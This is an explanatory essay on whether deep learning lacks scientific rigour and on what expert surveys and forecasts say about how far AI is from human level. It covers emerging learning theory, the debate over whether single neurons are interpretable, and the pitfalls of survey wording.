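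Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, thought the charge both insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he answered that inventions have almost always come before their theory. People had telescopes before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics.

As a warning, LeCun also recalled that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because training them came with no guarantee of finding a good solution. They turned to methods with proofs, although networks already worked well in many situations. LeCun compared this to searching for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. He included random-feature methods, the subject of the award-winning paper, among those that people had studied because they were easier to analyse theoretically.

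Both sides agreed that theory was missing, and Rahimi and Recht had not claimed that inventors need it. If anything, LeCun's examples support the idea that deep learning was young in 2017, since in each one the theory came after the invention. But he listed only technologies that eventually got a theory, so the list cannot show that deep learning will get one too.

### Three kinds of rigour

The word "alchemy" is used for several different failings, which Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Nguyen uses "conceptual rigour" for clarity about basic terms and assumptions, "epistemic rigour" for the standards by which findings become scientific knowledge, and "operational rigour" for making systems work reliably in practice.

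AI has little conceptual rigour. One collection contains some 70 definitions of intelligence, and experts disagree about whether similar systems are intelligent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that large language models are intelligent and understand language, while LeCun has said that current systems are not as smart as a household cat. Nguyen thinks the experts are considering different features, such as how a system behaves and how well it plans. He doubts that anyone will find a definition that suits everybody, but thinks people could at least say which feature they mean.

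He breaks epistemic rigour down into reproducibility, predictability and explainability. Deep learning should be easy to reproduce, because an experiment consists of code and data that anyone can copy. But two programs that implement the same algorithm can perform quite differently, and conclusions about which method is best often change when researchers vary the set-up. Someone may repeat an experiment, get the same score, and still be wrong to conclude that the method is better in general.

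Researchers can predict some things about deep learning, such as roughly how much a network's error will fall if they train it with more computing power. They cannot say in advance which inputs will differ too much from the training data for a network to handle. A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make a network confidently mislabel it, and nobody can reliably predict or prevent this. Nguyen contrasts predictions in deep learning with the law of gravity, which applies to objects on Earth and to the Moon's orbit. Few of these predictions extend so far beyond the cases they came from.

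People most often bring up alchemy when they discuss explainability. Nguyen points out that medicine also relies on treatments that nobody fully understands, yet people do not call it alchemy. He thinks deep learning is worse off for two reasons. Scientists in mature fields usually know at which level to study a question, such as the cell or the atom, but it is often unclear whether to explain a network's behaviour by its neurons, its layers, its training procedure or its data. Networks also learn features that have no obvious meaning, unlike an electron's mass or spin.

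Gradient descent generally finds good solutions in large networks, contrary to what older theory predicted. The method only moves in directions that reduce the error, so it was expected to get stuck at the first low point it reached, with the error still far above the minimum. Researchers now have partial explanations for why it works, but few that help engineers decide what to do.

AI has made most of its progress through rigorous practice rather than theory. Developers rely on testing for the reliability that aircraft engineers get partly from theory. These tests have well-known faults. Test questions may have appeared in a model's training data, and a small change in the choice of benchmarks can reverse the ranking of two methods. In one study, image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach because they had learned to rely on the background.

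In the AAAI panel's 2025 survey, 75 per cent of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was impeding research. Rahimi and Recht had made a similar complaint, asking mainly for better experiments. An opinion survey cannot measure how much faster the field would have moved with better evaluation, and the field moved quickly without it.

### The case that a theory is emerging

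By 2026 some theorists thought the explanations were coming. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose calling the new theory "learning mechanics". Just as mechanics explains how forces move objects, learning mechanics would explain how data and a training procedure change a network's connections. It would mostly predict totals and averages, as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. The paper gives five lines of evidence: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, the behaviour of infinitely large networks, simple laws found by experiment, a better understanding of training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share.

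Theorists can solve some networks, such as deep linear networks. The output of a deep linear network is always a straight-line function of its input, so it can do little of interest, but it still learns in a complicated way. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, such a network learns stronger patterns in its data before weaker ones. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns before complex ones.

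The best-known experimental laws are scaling laws. For a given type of network, they relate the loss $L$, a measure of prediction error, to the amount of computing power $C$. In the simplest form,

$$L = aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants measured by experiment. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, multiplying the computing power by ten multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. The next tenfold increase reduces it by the same 11 per cent. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the size of the network. They let developers estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it, but nobody can reliably calculate $\alpha$ in advance for realistic networks, or say for certain why the law has this form.

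Theorists have got further with a regularity called the edge of stability. In experiments that used all the training data at every step of gradient descent, the curvature of the loss rose to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed near it. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps. In a simple bowl with curvature $\lambda$, each step changes the distance from the bottom from $x$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)x$, so when $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last and training should diverge. Later work explained that this doesn't happen in the networks because overshooting pushes them towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature down again. It is still unclear why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks.

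Image generators of different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models, though a 2026 study found that this depends heavily on the similarity measure. Behaviour shared by many designs is encouraging for theorists because its explanation probably does not depend on the details of any one design.

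### Moving training settings from small networks to large ones

A method that saves engineers money draws on both of the remaining lines of evidence. Before training a network, engineers must choose many settings, including the learning rate. They usually find good values by trial and error, which is too expensive for the largest models. They would like to tune a small network and reuse its settings on a large one, but under the usual set-up the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider (has more neurons in each layer).

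A network with a single hidden layer of $n$ neurons is enough to show the problem. Let its output be

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n^s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i h_i(x)$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the response of neuron $i$ to the input $x$, $v_i$ is the strength of its connection to the output, and $s$ is a number the designer chooses. Leaving out a factor that does not depend on width, one training step changes $v_i$ by $\eta h_i/n^s$. These changes add up instead of cancelling, so the output changes by about

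$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n^s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,\frac{\eta h_i}{n^s} = \eta\, n^{1-2s}\,\overline{h^2}$$

where $\overline{h^2}$ is the average of $h_i^2$. To keep this change the same at every width, the learning rate must be $\eta = \eta_0 n^{2s-1}$, with $\eta_0$ a constant. Each connection then changes by $\eta_0 n^{s-1}h_i$.

Designers traditionally set $s$ to ½, because a sum of $n$ random numbers typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Then the change in each connection shrinks as the network widens. It is ten times smaller with 10,000 neurons than with 100, and at infinite width it vanishes, although the output still changes. Changes in the connections leading into the neurons vanish too, so the neurons never learn to respond to anything new. Theorists call this "lazy" training. If $s$ is 1, each connection changes by $\eta_0 h_i$ at any width, the neurons can learn new features,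 and engineers can keep the same $\eta_0$ as the network grows.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the corresponding rules for networks with many layers. In 2022, Yang and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text. Under the usual set-up, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, but under the new rules it stayed almost constant. Engineers could therefore find the best rate on a small model and use it on a large one.

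This is a clear case of theory improving practice, and LeCun's critics in 2017 might have cited it had it been available. However, the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, whereas the width of a real network is much smaller than the size of its dataset. The method is useful only because the best settings stabilise quickly as networks get wider, which theorists can only partly explain.

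### Open questions and the charge of impossibility

Simon and colleagues set out ten open directions for research. Theorists still need solvable models that keep the non-linear behaviour of real networks, and a way to predict the exponents in scaling laws. They would like to remove the need to choose training settings. They disagree about the definition of "feature learning". Many assume that a practical network roughly approximates an infinite one, but nobody has stated that assumption precisely or proved it.

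Simon and colleagues reject the view that neural networks are too mysterious for a theory. They argue that networks are hard to explain because they are complex, not because anything about them is hidden. Researchers know the equations that govern training, can record every connection at every step, and can rerun the process with one thing changed. Researchers in few other fields have this much access to what they study.

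Complex systems can still be predictable in useful ways. The path of turbulent water through a pipe is hard to calculate, but engineers can predict whether the flow will be turbulent from the Reynolds number, which combines the pipe's diameter with the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. Simon and colleagues want a theory of neural networks that makes predictions at this level of detail, and they compare a complete description of a network to a map as large as the world.

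These replies make a strong case that partial theories are possible, and some already exist. But such theories may not answer the questions people most want answered, such as why a model gave a particular piece of bad advice. Simon and colleagues themselves write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". They accept that their theory would be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own, and that most large-scale measurements of networks follow no simple law, so their examples are selected successes.

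### Whether single neurons are understandable

Simon and colleagues leave questions of meaning to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do. In autumn 2026, researchers in that field were arguing about whether the most obvious part, the single neuron, could be understood by itself.

The usual view was that a single neuron did not represent a single concept. Researchers had found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, most famously one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network. Many groups did this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate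 the first in a more readable form.

In 2023 Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a very small language model for how understandable they were. The median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not guess what it did. OpenAI researchers found that year that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were understandable by their most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata started that OpenAI project and helped find the original example of superposition in 2019. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and that about another 7 per cent had two related jobs.

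Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings have spread from one meaning to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak a response one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. The models, the tools and the method of counting all changed during the three years in which the figure rose from 1.7 to 90 per cent, so the rise does not measure how much was discovered in that time.

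In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported evidence for the same conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This differs from what Cammarata measured, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions without ever contributing two at once.

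Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire tested a related model more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron responses in the model's specialised sections, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons. A second model could use these to tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage or a random one. They accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

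inneratom-ai, a little-known group, replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) that readable neurons may not add up to a readable network. The group measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate, because he was counting the jobs each neuron has. But someone who could describe every neuron perfectly would still need to understand how hundreds of thousands of them combined to produce a single token.

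For about six years, much of a research field organised its work around an account of neurons that one of its originators now rejects. Disagreement about something so basic is a good sign that a field is immature, like early electricians' disagreement about whether repulsion was fundamental. Some of Nguyen's case may need revising too. He gave unreadable features as a main reason why deep learning differs from other sciences, but if Cammarata is right, features are much more readable than people thought. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand networks completely, has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

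### From missing theory to missing methods

The models in these studies performed equally well whichever account of their neurons was correct. Missing theory is direct evidence that researchers do not understand their systems, but much weaker evidence that better methods exist. It supports that conclusion only if theory is more likely to be missing when better methods remain undiscovered.

In cryptography, missing theory was a sign of an immature field. Windows on Theory compares cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. For centuries, people invented ciphers by ingenuity and others broke them. Shannon gave an exact definition of perfect secrecy in 1949. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could listen to, which opened a new family of methods.

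Recht describes how something similar could happen in deep learning. Engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it well. A training procedure that reduces error faster may then do worse on new data because the design suits gradient descent, so engineers working by trial and error could reject a better method.

AI's history makes it harder to treat missing theory as a sign that the best methods are still undiscovered. Nguyen rates both symbolic AI and classical statistical learning highly for epistemic rigour, yet deep learning overtook both. These are only two cases, but they show that good theory is not a sign that a field has found the best methods.

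A theory can also show that better methods exist before anyone has found them, as Carnot's limit did for steam engines. In 1948 Shannon calculated the highest rate at which anyone could send messages reliably over a noisy line. Engineers then knew much better codes were possible, but they did not find practical ones close to his limit until 1993.

AI can keep progressing without a theory. Like the builders of steam engines, AI developers can measure how well their machines work, and Nguyen adds that they can train a system directly to score better on that measure. Doctors cannot experiment on patients so freely. Researchers introduced the transformer in the same year Rahimi gave his speech, and the models built on it improved enormously while theory lagged behind. Even in 2026, progress was speeding up in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

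Trial and error gets harder as models grow because each trial costs more, so engineers wanted a theory of how to transfer training settings from small models to large ones. Trial and error also works only when someone can score the result. Nguyen thinks that making AI safe will depend more on theory than making it capable does, because no benchmark can cover every situation in which a system might behave badly.

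## Surveys that ask how far AI has come

Researchers who cannot settle the question from history or theory can still judge from their own experience. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, began collecting such judgements in 2012. He had just attended a conference on his old specialty, the use of probability in AI, which made him think about how far the field had come in 21 years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years it had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability.

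A few others at the conference who had been in the field as long roughly agreed. Over the next five years Hanson put the question to researchers he met at talks and workshops, about 15 experts in all.

### Turning a fraction into years

Fractional progress is the share of the distance from a past starting point to a stated goal that a field has covered. If a field covers a fraction $f$ in $t$ years and keeps up the same pace, the whole distance takes $t/f$ years, and the time left is

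$$T = \frac{t}{f} - t$$

If a field has covered 5 per cent of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years at that rate, which leaves 380. If it has covered 10 per cent, the whole distance takes 200 years, which leaves 180. When the fraction is small, a slight change in it changes the estimate a great deal, so an answer of 4 per cent instead of 5 adds a century.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, which include these:

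| Researcher | Subfield | Year | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
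| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Cardie and Kautz were both judging progress in language. Kautz answered three years later and had noticed progress speeding up, yet he gave half Cardie's figure. They probably had different ideas of what counts as one per cent of the way. OpenAI's claim to be 80 per cent of the way to an AI researcher has the same problem.

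Hanson sensibly asked people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. Even so, two of his experts said programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) were already better than people at the start of those twenty years.

### 372 years or 36

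In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. Each estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their subfield had covered since they joined it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies Hanson's arithmetic to both groups' answers. Counting from 2020, the median time left was 372 years for Hanson's experts and 36 years for the 2016 respondents. Mitchell's answer also implies 372 years, since eight of her 380 years had passed by 2020.

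Hanson had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. Among the 2016 respondents, experience made a large difference too:

| Time in subfield | Respondents | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

One possible reason is that progress has accelerated, so a long career includes many slow early years that lower the average. In 2016, 67 per cent of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the subfield. But only four of the nine experts who answered Hanson on this point saw any acceleration.

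Accelerating progress can greatly shorten the estimated time remaining. Suppose a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years. At a constant pace, it would need another 380 years to cover the rest. But suppose its pace doubles every decade. If it covers one unit in the first decade and two in the second, those three units are 5 per cent of the distance, so the whole distance is 60 units. After $n$ decades the field has covered $2^n - 1$ units, which reaches 60 when $n$ is about 5.9. That is 59 years from the start, or 39 from now.

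It is less clear that acceleration explains the gap between newcomers and veterans. Its effect would be largest if all the progress in a subfield came in the last 5 years. Someone with 5 years in the subfield and someone with 20 would then have seen the same progress, and the veteran's estimate would be four times the newcomer's. The actual medians, counted from 2016, were 146 years for veterans and 28 for newcomers, a ratio of more than five. Careers longer than 20 years would raise the limit somewhat. Nearly all the progress in image recognition may have come after 2012, though that is an extreme assumption for machine learning as a whole. But the veterans' median comes from eight people, so one or two different answers could have changed it a lot.

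AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Who was surveyed probably matters too. The 2016 respondents had all published at leading machine-learning conferences, so they worked in the part of AI that was doing best. Hanson's group included people in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, subfields that do not appear in the 2016 answers. New researchers also tend to choose subfields that are making progress.

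Before the 2016 results came in, *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) listed nine possible reasons why the answers of Hanson's experts implied a wait of centuries, while other experts, asked directly for a date, said thirty or forty years. Perhaps Hanson, who had already published his own estimate, drew similar ones from the people he talked to. Perhaps researchers regard steady exponential growth as "no acceleration", in which case extrapolating along a straight line misreads them, as in the example above. Or perhaps people asked for a date take an inside view, thinking about the details of their own project and underestimating how long it will take, while people asked about past progress take the outside view.

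The 2016 survey counts against that last suggestion. The median answer to its direct question was 40 years, or 36 from 2020, which is also what the fractions implied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the two methods also gave fairly close results in 2023, at 24 and 19 years. Hanson's long estimates therefore seem to result more from his choice of respondents than from his question. The agreement between the methods does not show that either figure is right, because someone who already has a date in mind may choose a fraction to match.

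Seniority also had little effect on the dates that respondents stated directly in 2016. If veterans believed that AI had much further to go, they should have given later dates. But they may have known that progress was slow in the early years and allowed for it, which a calculation that assumes a constant pace does not account for.

### The answers in hindsight

By 2026, enough time had passed to compare some of the answers Hanson collected with actual progress. If progress continued at a constant pace, Mitchell's estimate would put analogical reasoning 8.5 per cent of the way to human level that year, and Cardie's would put language at 33 per cent.

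Mitchell's own research used puzzles with strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? The solver has to notice that the last letter moved one place along the alphabet and do the same to *ijk*. Language models now solve puzzles like this routinely. Analogical reasoning includes much more than letter puzzles, and no test covers all of it, but 8.5 per cent is very hard to defend for models that carry out research projects.

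Cardie's figure looks too low as well. In 2012 Hanson said the most impressive demonstration at his conference was a system that described short videos in sentences. Human judges found 26.7 per cent of its sentences true, and only 7.9 per cent accurate and relevant enough to describe something important in the video. Today people give models long written instructions and get back working software, which is more than a third of the way to human ability with language.

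Mitchell reported no noticeable acceleration, and she may have been right about the twenty years she was judging. Her subfield later changed because of a general method from outside it, training large networks to predict text. An expert looking back over one subfield is unlikely to foresee such a change. The possibility of such changes also undermines the assumption that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. As Grace and colleagues point out, a few very successful methods could automate every task while researchers working on other methods were still most of the way from human level.

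Husfeldt's estimate for explanations has held up better. In 2023, 61 per cent of the researchers who answered the question thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn a typical leading system's true reasons for a choice. Three years later, specialists were still arguing over whether single neurons have understandable jobs. So the respondents greatly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they may have been close on how well people would understand it.

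These errors do not vindicate the shorter estimates. The 2016 respondents' answers point to 2056, and nobody can check that yet.

### Dates for human-level AI

A forecast date for human-level AI depends on both how much remains to be discovered and how fast researchers will discover it. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2047 may think that little remains, or that a great deal remains and researchers will find it quickly. Date forecasts are more useful as a test of how well experts judge the state of their field, because many researchers have answered nearly the same questions over several years.

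In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They asked others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each respondent matched three probabilities with three years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's points, then averaged the curves.

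AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey with a less demanding definition, under which machines had only to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
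| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 (over 90% of tasks) | Not reported |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in about fourteen months. The later survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest, so the change of sample does not explain the shift. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 during those months. A good forecaster may revise a date that sharply after surprising news, but language models had already been improving for years while the forecasts hardly moved.

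The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues offers a rare check on how individuals' forecasts change, because it matched 49 respondents to their 2016 answers. As a group, they had moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the change was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that three more years of watching the field had brought them closer to the dates their colleagues would give in 2023.

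Where respondents had studied made a surprising difference to their forecasts. In 2016, those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74 years, even though they all published in the same places and could read the same papers. In 2023, respondents from Asia still expected it about 11 years earlier than everyone else.

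### How the wording changes the date

In each AI Impacts survey, half the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year. Both formats describe the same belief, so they should give the same result. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. This gap is larger than the change in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

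The gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations is larger still, at 69 years in 2023 and more in the earlier surveys. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the 2023 results, consider several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured more physical work, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

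Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the individual answers and found that the gap between tasks and occupations was present before any curves were fitted. Among people who supplied years, the median time to a 50 per cent chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those who supplied probabilities, the median chance was 50 per cent for all tasks within 40 years and 10 per cent for all occupations within 50.

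He also found that many people thought the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100 was almost impossible, while many others thought it almost certain. The average falls between the two groups, so it reflects few people's views. Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, used medians instead of means, and got 2073, though he was not sure that medians were the better choice. He also found that people had quoted the earlier date, for tasks, much more often than the later one, for occupations.

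The estimates from any one survey therefore deserve little trust, but changes between surveys are more reliable. Similar people answer almost the same questions each time, so the effects of wording should stay roughly constant, and the thirteen-year shift is good evidence that opinion changed.

The results may also depend on who answers. In 2023, 15 per cent of those invited took part, which is not unusual for a survey of this size. Industry workers were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the companies that build the leading models were under-represented. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence might arrive. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the forecasts are rough estimates and there is little reason to think them highly reliable. The group ran the survey again in 2024 and was still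 preparing the results in October 2025.

### Forecasts that have come due

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, identifies the underlying problem as forecasters' lack of a track record. Human-level AI has not yet arrived, so no one can have shown skill at predicting it. Predictions of nearer milestones give a partial test of that skill.

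In 2023 respondents put even odds on AI proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years. They put the same odds on AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input within 27 years, or by 2050. Experts in another survey, in 2025, disagreed widely. A quarter gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 81 per cent.

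That survey was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. Because the institute surveys the same people every month, it can track how their views change and compare their forecasts with results.

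An early question in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), wrongly reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario. A critic explained the error in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Someone who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose a scenario answers 30, and so does someone who is 99 per cent sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55 per cent chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording within weeks.

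The critic also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, with AI able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. With no option for stagnation, panellists might take that level as the natural minimum. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. Neither side can show how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers without a second version of the question.

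The panel's later question about dates avoids the confusion over percentages, because the answer is the probability of a definite event. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. Panel members estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system had to be on sale and outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

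The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance and, supposing it happened, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Because the experts' date assumes that it happens, their overall chance of it happening by 2050 is only about 40 per cent (80 per cent times 50 per cent). That chance would reach 50 per cent some years later, probably before 2065, the date by which the experts gave a 75 per cent chance of arrival if it arrives at all. The definition also leaves out physical work, so the similarity to the 2023 survey's date of 2047 does not mean that opinion has not changed.

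The same panellists forecast what METR's time horizon for software tasks would be at the end of 2026, measured at an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

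Other forecasters have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of mostly junior AI professionals who chose to take part. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, far earlier than the institute's experts did. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the surveyed group underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

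Accurately predicting a year's benchmark scores is some reason to listen to a forecaster, but judging how far away human-level AI is takes a different skill. Scores can keep rising as predicted while AI still lacks an ability that no benchmark measures. A date of 2030 or 2050 also doesn't show whether the forecaster expects today's methods to reach human-level AI, which the AAAI panel asked researchers directly in 2025.

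## Surveys that ask whether current methods are enough

In summer 2024 Francesca Rossi, then president of the AAAI, brought together 24 experienced researchers to describe where AI research was heading. Their report, published in March 2025, has a chapter on each of 17 topics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) also surveyed the society's wider community and received 475 replies. Of the respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

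In one question, respondents judged how likely "scaling up" current AI approaches was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Futurism's *Tip the Scales* reported that 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

### Who answered the question

Respondents could skip whole themes, and many did:

| Theme | Share of the 475 who answered | People |
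|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Just over 55% | About 260 |
| Perception and reality of AI | 36% | About 170 |
| Agents | 35% | 167 |
| Ethics and safety | 34% | 160 |
| Embodied AI | 31% | About 150 |

AAAI reports its percentages for agents and ethics with enough decimal places to work out how many people answered. On agents, for example, 29.34 and 68.86 per cent correspond to 49 and 115 people out of 167.

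If the AGI theme drew a similar response, about 150 to 260 people answered the question on scaling, and the sceptics made up 24 to 42 per cent of the whole sample. The rest didn't necessarily disagree with them, but people who choose to answer questions about AGI may hold stronger views on it than those who skip them.

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the 76 per cent as a share of all 475 respondents. Live Science also replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made the same replacement in its headline but not in its text.

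The original wording is broader because it also covers methods such as training robots by trial and error. Anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches will be enough must also doubt that scaling language models alone will be. But the press version wrongly suggests that respondents may have expected another existing method to succeed.

AAAI also did not ask whether current models were a dead end. A method that is insufficient by itself can still be part of a solution, as search was in AlphaGo. "Unlikely" is also vague, because one person may use it for a 5 per cent chance and another for 30 per cent. The Decoder adds that the field has no agreed definition of AGI or test for it.

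Researchers can doubt that current methods are enough while still thinking well of recent progress and supporting further research. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey about natural language processing, found that 57 per cent of respondents agreed that recent research had brought the field significantly closer to AGI, which the survey deliberately left undefined. The Decoder reports that 70 per cent of AAAI's respondents opposed pausing AGI research until safety mechanisms were in place.

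### What respondents thought was missing

AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8 per cent said at least half, including 24.8 per cent who said three quarters or more. The other 38.2 per cent thought a quarter or less would be enough. The Decoder described this as a strong consensus, but a minority of nearly four in ten seems too large for that description.

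The meaning of "half symbolic" is also unclear. When a language model writes a program, runs it and reads the result, a symbolic system does the calculation. The combined system may be almost entirely a neural network if we count its parts, but mostly symbolic if we count the steps in its calculation.

Only 23.7 per cent thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. Many respondents therefore seem to have thought that reaching human level requires symbolic methods, even though reasoning itself does not. The panel's chapter on reasoning includes among its open questions whether AGI will need further breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic reasoning.

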